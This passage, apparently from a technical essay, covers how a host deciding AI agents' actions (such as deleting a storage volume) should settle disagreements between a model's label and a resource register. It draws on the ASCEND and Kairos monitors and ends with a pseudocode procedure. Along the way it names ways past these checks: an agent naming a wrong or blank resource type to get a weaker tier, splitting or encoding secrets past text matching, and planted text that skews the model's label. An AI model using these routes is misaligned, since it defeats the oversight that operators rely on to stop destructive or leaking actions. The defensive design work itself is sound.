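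The same rule would be dangerous for "checkout-tmp-2", because the estimate "test" would allow the deletion at once, before anyone had a reason to produce the register's entry. The rule suits cases where the provisional label is the restrictive one and the person affected will notice and can correct it.

### Blank entries

Any rule that uses a record needs a default for when the record is missing. Microsoft's bank-support rule treats a customer with no risk tier as "standard", so a VIP whose tier nobody entered gets no protection. ASCEND instead treats an unlisted resource type as "critical" and multiplies the risk score by 1.5 until an administrator adds an entry.

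However, ASCEND applies no override or multiplier when the agent leaves the type out of its request, so omitting the type results in a weaker check than naming an unlisted one. A host should treat a missing type at least as strictly as an unlisted one, or reject the request as incomplete.

Strict defaults also slow down new work, because every new kind of resource triggers a review until somebody lists it. The delay is easier to accept if staff add an entry during the review, because if they only approve the one action, the next request will trigger another review.

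A check can also fail to return an answer. In Kairos, a language model decides by default whether to allow held actions, but the operator can assign this to a person or another program. If the call to the model fails or its answer is unreadable, Kairos treats that as a refusal, so these failures can only block actions.

### Looking up the right entry

A correct record doesn't help if the host looks up the wrong one. ASCEND uses the type that the agent puts in its own request as the key to the administrator's table. Here is what could happen to a request that concerns the same production database each time. The first row's values come from OW-KAI Technologies, and the other type names and the "low" entry are invented:

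| Type the agent writes | Tier that ASCEND applies | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| "database" (listed as critical) | critical | 2.0 |
| "datastore" (not listed) | critical | 1.5 |
| "static-assets" (listed as low) | low | 0.5 |
| nothing | no override | none |

The administrator's classification takes precedence wherever there is one, but the agent determines which classification applies by naming the type. An honest agent could name the wrong type by mistake, and an attacker who controls the agent's output could do so on purpose. The rule that "agents cannot downgrade" would then hold only for agents that name the type correctly.

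The host should instead look up the volume by the identifier in the call and read the type and stage from that entry. Even if the model supplies the wrong identifier, the host will then check the volume that the call would delete. Microsoft's Teams policy similarly takes the channel's identifier from the call and gets the members from the server.

Looking up a record by name is riskier than looking it up by identifier, because two environments may each contain a volume called "checkout-tmp-2". If a name matches several entries, the host should refuse to proceed until it has a unique identifier. If the model chose between the entries, the decision would again depend on its estimate.

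Old copies of a register can cause similar trouble. ASCEND stores the result of each lookup for five minutes to save time, but clears the stored results whenever an administrator changes an entry. A host that doesn't clear its copy when the register changes could act on the old label for as long as the copy lasts.

### Why trust and secrecy need opposite defaults

Kairos shows why a host can't apply one rule, such as "treat them as low", to unknown values everywhere. Before an agent's action takes effect, the monitor checks whether the values that steer it, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a trusted source. It also checks whether the action carries any secret that its destination isn't allowed to receive.

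In both checks the monitor compares text, and in both it can fail to recognise a value. The consequences are very different:

| What the monitor fails to recognise | What happens |
|---|---|
| A trusted value, such as an account number that the user gave in a slightly different format | The action waits for review |
| A secret, such as a private key that the agent has split in two | The secret could leave |

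Hempel and colleagues therefore set a stricter test for trusting a value than for treating an action as carrying a secret. A value is trusted only if all of it matches a value from a trusted source, ignoring capitals and spaces. An action carries a secret if it contains any piece of text from a sensitive source, for example inside a web address.

The same reasoning applies to blank fields in access control. Suppose a person may open a file if their clearance is at least as high as the file's sensitivity. A missing clearance should count as the lowest level, and a missing sensitivity as the highest. If both defaulted to the lowest level, someone with no recorded clearance could open a file with no recorded sensitivity.

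Kairos follows this reasoning only in part. If the operator hasn't declared a source, Kairos treats it as untrusted, which is cautious, but also as public, so the secrecy check wouldn't protect a private key in a folder that the operator forgot to list. Treating everything undeclared as secret would hold up a large share of ordinary work. In practice, an operator can leave trusted sources off the list, since this only causes extra reviews, but must list every sensitive one.

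Matching text also has limits that no default can fix. The monitor can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one, and an agent can get a secret past the check by deliberately encoding it. Hempel and colleagues exclude deliberate encoding from their claims of prevention.

### A procedure for disagreements

The following procedure is a synthesis. It combines parts of Purview, ASCEND, Kairos and the guidance on EPSS, and nobody has tested the combination. The host goes down the list and stops at the first line that settles the request:

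```text
id    = the identifier in the call that will run
entry = the register's entry for id

if there is no entry:
    hold the action, ask the owner, log the gap
if the entry permits the action but is out of date:
    refresh it, or treat it as missing
if the entry forbids the action:
    block, and log the model's label if it differs
if the model's label also permits the action:
    allow
if a mistaken permission would cost little:
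    allow, and log the disagreement
otherwise:
    hold the action and ask the owner
```

Only record entries that permit an action need to be recent. An outdated "test" label on a storage volume can allow production data to be destroyed, whereas the owner can correct a needless block caused by an outdated "production" label. The age limit should depend on how quickly the fact changes. Six months may be reasonable for a security clearance but far too long for a storage volume's stage.

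A model estimate below the register's sensitivity rating never opens access, but a log of such estimates is useful. In the invented company, four out of five resources that the register listed as sensitive and the model as public were harmless. Someone who reviewed the log would find many restrictions the company no longer needs.

When the model's estimate is higher than the record, the host holds the action only if a mistake would be expensive enough to justify holding it, given how often the model's warnings are right. The host can use the same cost threshold as the invented company.

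**Review.** The owner should see both labels, where each came from and how old the register's entry is. Kairos identifies a value to its reviewing model as coming from a particular file, not from the user's message. It avoids the word "untrusted" because language models tend to treat it as a verdict, and people may well do the same. The owner's answer should apply only to this action, and the service should check the entry again at the moment of deletion in case it has changed.

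If the register is wrong, its owner should correct the entry so that the same disagreement doesn't recur on the next request. The agent that asked for the action must not make the correction. The corrected entry also needs a new date, because some recorded facts change. A test volume can go into production next week, whereas a date of birth never changes, so OpenAI can stop estimating a user's age after one verification.

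The register lists "checkout-tmp-2" as "production", so the host blocks the deletion and logs that the model's label was different. If the live service has moved elsewhere, the owner changes the entry to "test". The agent can then retry the deletion, which both labels now permit.

One objection is that letting the stricter label win blocks too much work. In the invented company, following the register alone needlessly restricts 95 harmless resources. Always using the stricter label raises that number to about 847 and protects only 47 or 48 more sensitive ones. Kairos provides some measured evidence. When Hempel and colleagues refused every action that the fixed policy couldn't clear, the agent completed 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 85.1 percent when a language model reviewed the held actions. The stricter version stopped no measurably larger share of the attacks, although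 the researchers ran each version only once.

The procedure reduces this problem, because the model's warning can hold only actions where a mistake would do serious harm, but it doesn't eliminate it. An attacker could plant text that makes the model answer "production" and so delay a legitimate deletion, and an owner who gets many false warnings may start approving actions without reading them. The host should track what share of holds turn out to be justified. If the share is as low as the 1.3 percent in the case where the model repeated most of the register's mistakes, the host should log the warnings without holding the actions.
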